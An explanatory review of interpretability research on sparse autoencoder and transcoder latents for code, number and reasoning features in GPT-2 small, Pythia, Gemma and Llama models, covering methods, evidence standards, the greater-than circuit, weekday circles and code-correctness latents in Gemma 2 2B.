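# Code, arithmetic and multi-step reasoning features in mid-sized open language models

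## What are sparse autoencoder latents, and which models are compared?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, which has its own direction and a strength that varies with the text. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as apostrophes or Polish surnames.

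Some latents respond to program code, digits or written-out reasoning. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters, people usually describe such latents as shallow, because a latent that fires on semicolons may have nothing to do with what the program computes. Open models with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters, including some in the Gemma, Llama and Pythia families, write better code and are better at arithmetic. Their latents might therefore represent more of what the code or arithmetic means, or they might respond to the same surface text. Finding a latent that activates on code is much easier than showing that the model uses it.

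### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. After the last layer, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The logits determine each token's probability.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions. If $x$ is the vector at some token position, then

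$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Because each part only ever adds its output, the vector at any depth is a running total of everything below it. That running total is the residual stream. (In Pythia both parts take the same $x$ and work in parallel, a small difference.)

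An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron responds to a weighted combination of the numbers in its input and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response, to the output. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, so it usually can't be read as standing for one thing. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, work from a hypothesis called superposition. The residual stream of Pythia-70M has 512 numbers per token, so it can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. To represent more features than that, the model must let their directions overlap. Overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are present at once, but it means that any single neuron responds partly to many features.

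Superposition is a working hypothesis with known exceptions. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) mentions published modifications and counterexamples but still adopts the hypothesis as a framework.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the overlapping directions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the encoder and decoder as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

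Here $x$ is the activation, $f(x)$ lists the strength of every latent, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $i$. Lieberum and colleagues use "feature" for the concept a model supposedly represents and "latent" for the unit the SAE learned, a useful distinction that much of the literature does not make.

Training minimises a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity penalty:

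$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

$S$ is either the sum of the latents' strengths (the L1 penalty) or the number of latents that are not zero (L0), and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. The function $\sigma$ determines which latents stay active, and three versions are common:

- ReLU keeps every positive value and sets the rest to zero, and an L1 penalty during training pushes most values down.
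- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty at all.
- JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent, and otherwise sets it to zero.

For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder measures how far the activation extends along each direction, and the decoder bias is zero. The activation $x = (3, 4)$ then gives the values 3, 4 and 5. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the third, which reconstructs the activation exactly, since $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$. Latents 1 and 2 together would also reconstruct it, since $3d_1 + 4d_2 = (3, 4)$, but that takes two active latents instead of one and a total strength of 7 instead of 5. A penalty on either the number of active latents or their total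 strength therefore favours using the third latent alone.

With ReLU and no encoder bias, all three latents are active and their sum is $(6, 8)$, twice too large. A bias of $-4$ on each turns off the first two but cuts the third from 5 to 1, so the SAE rebuilds only $(0.6, 0.8)$. JumpReLU with a threshold of 4.5 turns off the same two and leaves the third at 5, which gives the correct $(3, 4)$. Real ReLU dictionaries can adjust their encoder weights to reduce this problem, but *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) finds that the L1 penalty shrinks activations towards zero.

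Reconstructions are never exact in practice, and how bad they look depends a good deal on the measure. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 and replaced the model's true activations with the dictionary's output. This preserved 98.2 percent of performance on a scale where deleting the activations scores zero. But the modified model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The second comparison seems more informative for code and arithmetic, because the missing part could easily be what a computation needs.

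### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAE latents describe a state of the model at one place. They do not say how an MLP got from one state to the next, because thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between a latent below the MLP and a latent above it. Dunefsky and colleagues get round this with a transcoder. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so that its loss is

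$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

where $z(x)$ holds the strengths of the transcoder's latents. Once the transcoder stands in for the MLP, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one at the same token is a simple product: the earlier latent's strength, times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. In the toy dictionary, a latent of strength 5 that writes $(0.6, 0.8)$ contributes $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ to a later latent that reads along $(1, 0)$. Only the strength depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fact about the weights and holds for every input.

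Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to the model's vocabulary to compute, without looking at any text, which tokens would most activate one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small. They got "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

Transcoders have two common extensions. A skip transcoder adds a linear map from input to output, so the latents can model the nonlinear part. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones, which suits features spread over several layers.

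An attribution graph shows how latents interact to produce a model's output on a single prompt. Researchers at Anthropic developed the method in 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as collecting the latents that fire on the prompt, calculating how much each one contributes to the others and to a chosen next token, and removing those that matter little. A reader can then trace the remaining graph, for instance from the digits of a sum through intermediate latents to the answer. In the paper's trials on Gemma 3 1B, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for a given share of the influence. The open library circuit-tracer automates these steps, and Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for browsing latents, now runs it for Gemma 3 as well.

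An attribution graph describes a substitute network in which transcoders replace the MLPs and the attention patterns are frozen. It does not explain why the model attended where it did, and the substitute may reach the right answer by a different route from the original. This concern has grown recently. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites a post by Georg Lange and others whose title states that cross-layer transcoders have an incentive to learn unfaithful circuits, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) has the subtitle "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". If the subtitle is right, some transcoder latents mix unrelated concepts just as neurons do, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. An attribution graph is best treated as a detailed hypothesis that still has to be tested on the original model.

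### What counts as evidence that a latent means something

Studies of code and number latents often use five kinds of evidence. They are listed below from weakest to strongest, based on how well they show whether a latent takes part in a computation.

**Top activating texts.** The researcher runs the model over a large body of text and reads the passages where the latent activates most strongly. Dunefsky and colleagues did this blind in Pythia-410M, for 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same layer. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. But 6 of those 41 and 16 of those 38 appeared to fire on a single token regardless of context, so an interpretable latent may represent nothing more complex than a token. The method also covers only the strongest activations, and weaker ones may have a different cause.

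**Automated labels.** A million latents are too many for people to read the top texts of each, so a language model writes a short description of each one. These descriptions tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every "stop" still gets a high score under a common scoring method, because the score depends mostly on catching true cases and drops little for false ones. The same could happen with a label like "Python code", which would fit a latent for indentation and a latent for an undefined variable about equally well.

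**Prediction on held-out data** can test a latent's label or the latent itself. The first kind of test uses the label, which is otherwise a guess, to predict where the latent fires on new text. Cunningham and colleagues scored labels by the correlation between predicted and actual activity, and the first five latents in one Pythia dictionary ranged from 0.57 (the digit 5, plus some names) down to −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object"). The second kind uses the latent to predict a property of the text, such as whether a program contains a bug. Gao and colleagues tested dictionaries on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, each time keeping the single latent that did best. Success shows that the latent carries information about the property, but not that the model uses that information, or that the latent tracks the property itself rather than something correlated with it (buggy programs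 might just be shorter). The data must be new because, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will separate almost any two sets of texts by luck.

**Steering** means changing a latent's strength and observing the effect on the output. For transcoders, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ to the MLP's output and then lets the model continue running, where $z$ holds the latents' original strengths and $z'$ the altered ones. Steering gives causal evidence that the direction can change the output, although perhaps only at strengths that never occur naturally. The measure of success also needs checking. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 models towards refusing requests and counted any response containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal,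 so a latent that only made apologies more likely would also have counted as a success.

**Ablation** sets a latent to zero to show what the model loses without it, on inputs where the latent was naturally active. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that fires on apostrophes, the model's prediction of "s", as in "let's", fell the most. Activation patching belongs at the same level. They also ran a model on a sentence about Alice and Bob, copied in latents from a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and measured how far the output moved towards the output for the second sentence.

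If ablating a latent has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because other latents may carry the same information. An effect doesn't prove that the latent represents something more abstract than surface features of the text. The apostrophe latent, for example, responds to a particular token, and the model still uses it. To show that a latent does arithmetic, an ablation would need to impair the model's sums, leave its handling of other text containing numbers unchanged, and change the answer in a way predicted from the latent's supposed role.

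### The models and their public dictionaries

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Training text (share of code) | Dictionary widths | Released (model; dictionary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | about 120M | 12 | WebText, pages linked from Reddit (not published) | OpenAI: 32K and 131K among others | 2019; 2024 |
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 6 | The Pile (about 8% from GitHub) | multiples of 512 | 2023; 2023 |
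| Pythia-410M | 410M | 24 | The Pile | multiples of 1,024; also transcoders | 2023; 2023–24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 24 | The Pile | SAEs and transcoders from Dunefsky and colleagues | 2023; 2024 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 32 | The Pile | none listed on Neuronpedia | 2023; – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6B | 26 | Web text, code, science articles (not published) | Gemma Scope: 16K and 65K on all layers, up to 1M on three | 2024; July 2024 |
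| Gemma 2 9B | 9B | 42 | As above | Gemma Scope: 16K and 131K on all layers, up to 1M on three | 2024; July 2024 |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 18 to 62 | Web text, code, mathematics (not published) | Gemma Scope 2: 16K and 256K on all layers, up to 1M on four | 2025; December 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 32 | Meta's own mixture (about 17%) | Llama Scope: 32K and 128K on all layers | 2024; 2024 |

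The name "Pythia" indicates little about a model's size. Pythia-70M, the only Pythia model in Neuronpedia's (2026) list of public dictionaries, is smaller than GPT-2 small, so results from it are not evidence about mid-sized models. Pythia-410M is also too small to count as mid-sized.

The Gemma Scope suite made much of the later work possible. Google DeepMind announced its release on 31 July 2024 (*Gemma Scope*, 2024). The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting variants with different sparsity. They cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in the 2B and 9B models. Lieberum and colleagues report using more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute.

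Its successor for Gemma 3 followed on 19 December 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The new release adds transcoders on every layer and versions for the chat-tuned models, but it includes cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B sizes. Gemma 2 2B has a separate cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 latents. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also mentions that the team has given basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

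Llama Scope provides 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, covering four positions in each of 32 layers at two widths. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) released another dictionary for the same model in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

Comparisons between these suites are complicated by differences in training text and snippet length, as well as in the underlying models. Llama Scope (He and colleagues) was trained on SlimPajama, a public collection that includes GitHub and Stack Exchange, rather than on Llama's own training text. Gemma Scope used text from the same distribution as the first Gemma models' training text. Gao and colleagues used 64-token snippets throughout, including for GPT-2 small, whereas Llama Scope used documents of up to 1,024 tokens. Sixty-four tokens is only a few lines of code, so a dictionary trained on snippets that short would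 be unlikely to learn a latent for a variable defined thirty lines earlier. This could account for some of GPT-2 small's reputation for shallowness, separately from any effect of the model's size or training data.

Even error figures are hard to compare across models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured 44 released dictionaries on the same text. The GPT-2 small dictionaries needed their inputs centred and rescaled first, so their errors refer to the rescaled inputs, while the Gemma and Llama dictionaries ran as released.

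The dictionaries released in 2026 are mostly for newer models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, at widths from 32K to 128K. The Alibaba suite used in the refusal experiment covers Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. It is trained on chat-tuned models and on educational web text, and its weights had not yet been released when the paper appeared. Neuronpedia also lists new dictionaries for Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and Gemma 4. The Gemma 4 dictionaries are from Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* (2026) and have a width of 131K for the 31B model. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) also announced pages for 8.6 million single neurons across nine models.

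## What do code and number latents in GPT-2 small respond to?

In 2024 Joseph Bloom released a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for the residual stream at each layer, and several later studies rely on them. Each dictionary has 24,576 latents and uses ReLU. Neuronpedia gives every latent a page with automated labels, here one by GPT-3.5 Turbo and one by GPT-4o mini. The page also lists the tokens the latent promotes, meaning those whose logits rise most when someone adds its direction to the residual stream, and how often it fires in a sample of about three million tokens of web text. Nine code and number latents, with their labels shortened:

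| Layer | Latent | Label by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Label by GPT-4o mini | Promoted tokens include | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15294 | numbers in a special character format | highly repeated or significant symbols | ½, ¾, ¼, » | 0.006% |
| 0 | 20617 | numbers related to dates | the number "26" | 26, 46, 266, 66 | 0.064% |
| 0 | 14954 | mathematical expressions and code | syntax in coding or markup | `}}`, `}}}`, `]]` | 0.021% |
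| 0 | 24058 | code with brackets, numeric calculations | common programming syntax | `((`, `([`, `[[` | 0.018% |
| 2 | 23613 | numbers throughout the text | statistical or numerical information | numbers, digits, percentages | 0.016% |
| 5 | 24483 | programming code and functions | keywords for function definitions | `func`, `__`, `foo`, `defer` | 0.020% |
| 6 | 4912 | code with specific characters and formatting | patterns resembling code | taboola, dict, blank, main | 0.025% |
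| 7 | 479 | return statements | statements that return values | TRUE, None, nil, NULL | 0.019% |
| 11 | 442 | code about functions and parameters | function and method definitions | ctx, input, options, params | 0.039% |

"Layer 0" means the residual stream before the first layer has run. At that point it holds only a vector for the token and a vector for its position, so the four layer 0 latents can only respond to individual tokens, not to the surrounding text. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens at the end. A layer 0 latent that fires on "26" will therefore promote "26", and its list of promoted tokens mostly shows which tokens have similar vectors, not which word is likely to come next.

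Latent 15294 in layer 0 has two labels that don't match. The second mentions repetition, which a layer 0 latent can't detect because it has no access to neighbouring tokens. The first is closer, but Neuronpedia gives ½ a score of 4.63 and the next token, ¾, only 2.13, so "the character ½" would probably be a better label than either. Neuronpedia shows no score for the two labels, so a reader can't tell from the page that they are poor fits. Latent 6761 in layer 0 also has mismatched labels, one reading "dates and numbers in a specific format" and the other about codes or identifiers, as does latent 2838 in layer 2, with one label about digits and another about digitization. The GPT-4o mini label for latent 20617 looks right, since Neuronpedia ranks "26" at the top of the latent's promoted tokens.

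The two bracket latents show how much a label can overstate what a latent responds to. Neuronpedia labels latent 14954 as related to mathematical expressions and code, and its label for latent 24058 includes numeric calculations. Both latents are in layer 0, where a pair of brackets looks the same in a calculation as in a web template.

Above layer 0, the latents can use context, and the promoted tokens become more informative. Neuronpedia's list of tokens promoted by latent 23613 in layer 2 includes the words "numbers", "digits" and "percentages" but no numerals. The latent may respond to discussion of numbers, or just to the word "numbers". The layer 5 latent on Neuronpedia promotes `func` and `defer`, two Go keywords.

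Latent 4912 in layer 6 has vague labels, but Neuronpedia's list of the tokens it promotes suggests that it may fire on underscores. The tokens "dict", "main", "blank", "self" and "LINE" all commonly follow an underscore, as in Python's `__dict__` and `__main__` or the `_blank` of web links. So does "taboola", the name of an advertising company whose web scripts use `_taboola`. This is a guess from the list alone, but it would be easy to check by testing the latent on underscores outside code.

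For the return-statement latent in layer 7, Neuronpedia lists `None`, `nil` and `NULL`, which are the empty values of different programming languages, along with "ees" and "Democr", which have no obvious connection to code. For the layer 11 latent, it lists common names for function parameters. Both latents seem to help predict what comes next in a program, which takes some knowledge of syntax, but neither list shows that the latent depends on what the program does.

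### A test for "shallow"

"Shallow" can be made into a claim that an experiment could refute. A latent is shallow if its activity follows the brackets, keywords or digits at and just before the current token, and doesn't change when the program's behaviour or the number's role changes. In symbols, if $x$ and $x'$ are two texts that share their last $n$ tokens but differ in meaning, then a shallow latent $i$ has

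$$f_i(x) \approx f_i(x')$$

The experimenter has to fix the window length $n$ in advance, because with a long enough window everything a model computes would count as a response to nearby tokens.

For the return-statement latent, one could compare these two beginnings of a Python function:

```
def is_empty(items): return
def first_item(items): return
```

The text from the opening bracket onwards is identical, but the first function should return true or false and the second should return an element of a list. If latent 479 fires equally on both, it counts as shallow on this pair. For a number latent, the texts might be "page 26" and "costs 26", with $n = 1$. Latent 20617 can't distinguish them because it is at layer 0. A model can still use a shallow latent, as Pythia does with its apostrophe latent.

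Much of Bloom's dictionary is probably shallow. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35 to 45 percent of its latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent mainly reconstruct common pairs. They ran each token through the model on its own and found that 76 percent of the layer 8 latents fired on at least one. Some of the remaining latents didn't fire on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. When Dooms and Wilhelm read the text that did activate these latents, the latents seemed to track meaning more.

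SAEs may learn single-token latents partly because some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others in the training text, so memorising them reduces error a lot. Dooms and Wilhelm gave their own SAEs a lookup table with one vector per token, so that the latents could represent the rest. Fewer than 5 percent of those latents fired on any single token. In a small blind rating of 20 latents per dictionary, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics), the lookup table raised the average for a TopK dictionary from 1.7 to 3.0. Bloom's dictionary scored 2.5. All of these dictionaries came from GPT-2 small, so a low score for one dictionary is weak evidence that the model itself represents little beyond single tokens.

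*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) grouped 2,048 of Bloom's layer 6 latents by the tokens that occur together near their strong activations. The groups included families for punctuation, code-like templates and particular languages. Grouping the latents by simple token counts matched the paper's predefined categories better (85 percent purity against 76). This is only weak evidence that the latents are shallow, because the categories were themselves based on whether those tokens consist of letters, digits or symbols, which meant that counting tokens was almost bound to do well.

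Some latents do depend on a wider context. Dunefsky and colleagues picked a random latent from a layer 8 transcoder, number 355, and tried to infer what it responds to without reading its top activating texts. They traced its inputs backwards through the weights and found contributions from a semicolon at the current token, a year such as 1973 at the token before it, and a surname at the one before that. An opening bracket a few tokens earlier also contributed. They guessed that the latent fires on semicolons inside academic citations, and the top texts confirmed this, for instance "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The label "semicolons" would have been too broad. The latent isn't shallow with a window of $n = 2$, but it probably is with $n = 10$.

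*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a number latent that appears to depend on more distant text. The texts that activate it most strongly are mostly numbered lists, and the examples pair the "17." at the start of one entry with the "16." at the start of an earlier one.

### How GPT-2 small completes a range of years

The best evidence that GPT-2 small does more than match surface text comes from a study of its components, done before Bloom's dictionary existed. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at which two digits it expected next. Any number above 32 makes sense. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the continuation $y$, their score is

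$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

The score runs from −100 to 100 percent, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 percent over 10,000 sentences. The probability it assigns to end years jumps just above the start year and drops again 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because wars and dynasties in the training text seldom last longer.

To find the parts of the model responsible, Hanna and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes one route through the network at a time. They replaced the start year with 01 and fed the resulting activations to a single component along a single path. A component that normally favours years above 32 then favours every year above 01, and the score falls. Working backwards from the output, they found four MLPs and seven attention heads. (Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has 12 heads that work independently of one another.) The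 computation goes roughly like this:

1. At the final "17", heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the last two digits of the start year and copy them over. The heads they examined raise the logit of YY itself above that of every other token.
2. MLP 8 processes this information and passes it on, mostly to later MLPs. Patching its direct path to the output lowered performance by 14 percent, and patching its paths through the other MLPs lowered it by 39 percent.
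3. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of all the years above YY.
4. MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after YY.

When only these components received the real start year and the rest of the network received 01, the score was still 72.7 percent. Swapping the two inputs gave −36.6 percent, so the circuit is necessary and mostly sufficient for the task.

Several neurons in MLP 10 can make the comparison together, but no single neuron can, because the cutoff has to move with the start year and only the strength of a neuron's output vector can change. Suppose one neuron fires for start years of 30 or later and boosts all years above 30, and another does the same with 60. A start year of 35 activates only the first neuron, while 65 activates both, so years above 60 get the largest boost. That cutoff is a little too low for 65, but more neurons would make it finer. Hanna and colleagues found that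 the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 add up to an imperfect version of greater-than.

Dunefsky and colleagues then replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder and ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". The latents whose activity varied most across these prompts fire for start years in a certain range and promote the years after that range. Their strongest inputs come through one attention head in layer 9, from early latents that respond to two-digit numbers. The weights alone show the same connection. Two-digit numbers are among the tokens that would most activate these inputs, although they make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

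To see how many latents the task needs, the transcoder study kept the most variable ones and set the others to zero. A handful of latents recovered most of the original performance, while reaching the same score with neurons took far more of them. But adding the 24th latent made the score drop sharply, because it promotes all years about equally. Even the complete transcoder did worse than the original MLP. The transcoder therefore gives a more readable but somewhat less accurate account of the comparison.

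The circuit is also sensitive to a number's role, although not reliably. Hanna and colleagues found that for an ascending list ("1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17"), the model used the year-range circuit plus one more MLP and two more heads. For a descending list that ended in "16YY, 16", it used a different set of components and gave roughly symmetric probabilities around YY. The last few tokens have the same form in both lists, so the earlier numbers must affect the model's computation.

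GPT-2 small gets other cases wrong. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it uses the same circuit and predicts a start year later than the end year, which is impossible. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", it always repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general mathematical ability, partly because a lookup table of which years follow which could produce the same behaviour. Even with a lookup table, the model would have to find the start year and select the right entries, which is more than a latent for digits does.

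### Weekdays and months arranged in circles

Each SAE latent has one direction, so a dictionary can hide any structure that takes several latents to represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are statistically independent, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds could be parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other and are usually both nonzero.

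They sorted Bloom's latents into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted them. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, one cluster arranges the days of the week in a circle in calendar order. Two others do the same for the months and for the years of the 20th century. The weekday, month and year clusters rank 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a model outside the three families, has similar circles for days and months. Someone browsing latents one by one could easily mistake a latent in the weekday cluster for a detector of the word "Monday" and miss the order.

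Engels and colleagues then tested whether models can do the arithmetic that the circles seem suited to, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't use them for this task. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the representation of the starting day to another point on its circle and replaced everything else at that position with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole layer from a prompt with the other day. In Mistral 7B, the intervention also worked with a circle obtained from SAE latents.

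In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B first adds ordinary numbers and then converts the total, so that six months after August becomes 6 + 8 = 14 and then February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from that question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The sum forms at the last token around layer 18, but they found a circle for the answer only in layers 22 to 25. Their version of the model got 92 percent of weekday questions and 82 percent of month questions right with different prompts. It adds using number representations that repeat every 2, 5 or 10, among other periods. Together the two studies suggest that the circle represents the starting day or month, while the addition happens elsewhere.

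The circle may not be continuous either. Engels and colleagues observed that in Mistral 7B "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, as if position on the circle could represent time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

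Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate weekday states which happen to lie in a ring. When they moved an early-layer activation around the ring at a constant speed, later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. They also found this pattern in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, although in GPT-2 XL it was clearest for movement along the ring. The result shows that a GPT-2 model can respond to position on the ring, but GPT-2 XL is much larger than GPT-2 small, so it remains unclear whether the small model does too.

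### What is still untested in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small can compare two years and keeps days and months in order, but it can't add to them, and it often fails when asked for the smaller of two numbers. "Shallow" is therefore too strong a description of the whole model, though it may well be right for the code latents. The evidence on those latents is mostly labels and promoted tokens, which don't show whether a latent's activation would change with a program's behaviour. Work on Java bugs has also used GPT-2 small's latents, but predicting bugs would not be enough to establish that the latents respond to program behaviour.

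Nobody seems to have published the comparison of matched programs for the return-statement latent or any other code latent in Bloom's dictionary. Nobody seems to have tested whether the greater-than latents fire as usual on the sentences where the war ends before it starts, either. The arithmetic task is little use for studying the weekday circle because GPT-2 small fails it. An easier task, such as completing "Monday, Tuesday," with the next day, could show whether changing the circle changes the model's answer.

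## Do latents in Gemma detect or cause faulty code?

Much of the interest in latents for faulty code goes back to Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer and found a latent that fired almost continuously after the misspelling of `right` as `rihgt` in a Python function for adding two numbers. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on function calls with invalid input. It did not fire on typos in English prose, so it isn't a general typo detector.

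When Templeton and colleagues fixed the latent at a high value on a prompt with bug-free code, the model made up an error message. When they fixed it at a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. In one case the model also rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on details of the prompt. The negative values are artificial, since the latent never goes below zero by itself.

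Some of the texts that activate the latent most strongly contain names that describe the failure in plain English, such as `thisFunctionCrashes`, `notAValidPythonModule` and `hahahaICrash`. Most of the other published examples are errors that would stop a program. It is unclear whether the latent would also activate on a function that runs but sorts a list in the wrong order. Templeton and colleagues don't claim that the latent covers every kind of error, and suspect that many other latents represent different kinds.

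GPT-2 small has latents with similar labels, but they seem to concern the word "bug" rather than faulty code. Neuronpedia labels one at layer 1 "occurrences of the term 'bug' related to software issues or errors" and links latent 5852 at layer 8 to terms about bugs and bug reporting.

### Four latents chosen in Gemma 2 2B

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that separate correct programs from incorrect ones. They used MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a set of about 1,000 short exercises. Each prompt contained a problem description, three tests and the comment `# Solution:`. The model wrote each program by always picking the most likely next token. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests, and 29.9 percent did. Tahimic and Cheng used half of the problems to choose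 latents, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for their experiments.

They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. A latent at that position can reflect how hard a problem looks or what kind of problem it is, but it can't respond to a mistake in the program, which the Claude latent seems to do.

The candidates came from the Gemma Scope dictionaries for all 26 layers. Tahimic and Cheng discarded latents that fire on more than 2 percent of general text and ranked the others in two ways. One was a t-statistic,

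$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{wrong}}^2/N_{\text{wrong}} + \sigma_{\text{right}}^2/N_{\text{right}}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's nonzero activations and $N$ is the number of programs. The other was a separation score, the difference in how often the latent fires at all:

$$s = f_{\text{wrong}} - f_{\text{right}}$$

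A latent that fires on every prompt, but more strongly before wrong programs, has a high $t$ and a separation of zero. Swapping "right" and "wrong" in the formulas gives the scores for latents that favour right programs. Tahimic and Cheng used the latents with the highest $t$ for prediction and those with the highest $s$ for steering:

| Layer | Latent | Purpose | Score | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
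| 19 | 5441 | predict wrong programs | t = 5.680 | `None`, `none`, `NONE`, the Japanese word for "none" |
| 16 | 14439 | predict right programs | t = 5.086 | word fragments, strings of Arabic letters |
| 16 | 11225 | steer towards right programs | s = 0.221 | spaces, tabs, comments |
| 25 | 2853 | steer towards wrong programs | s = 0.201 | variations of "eight" |

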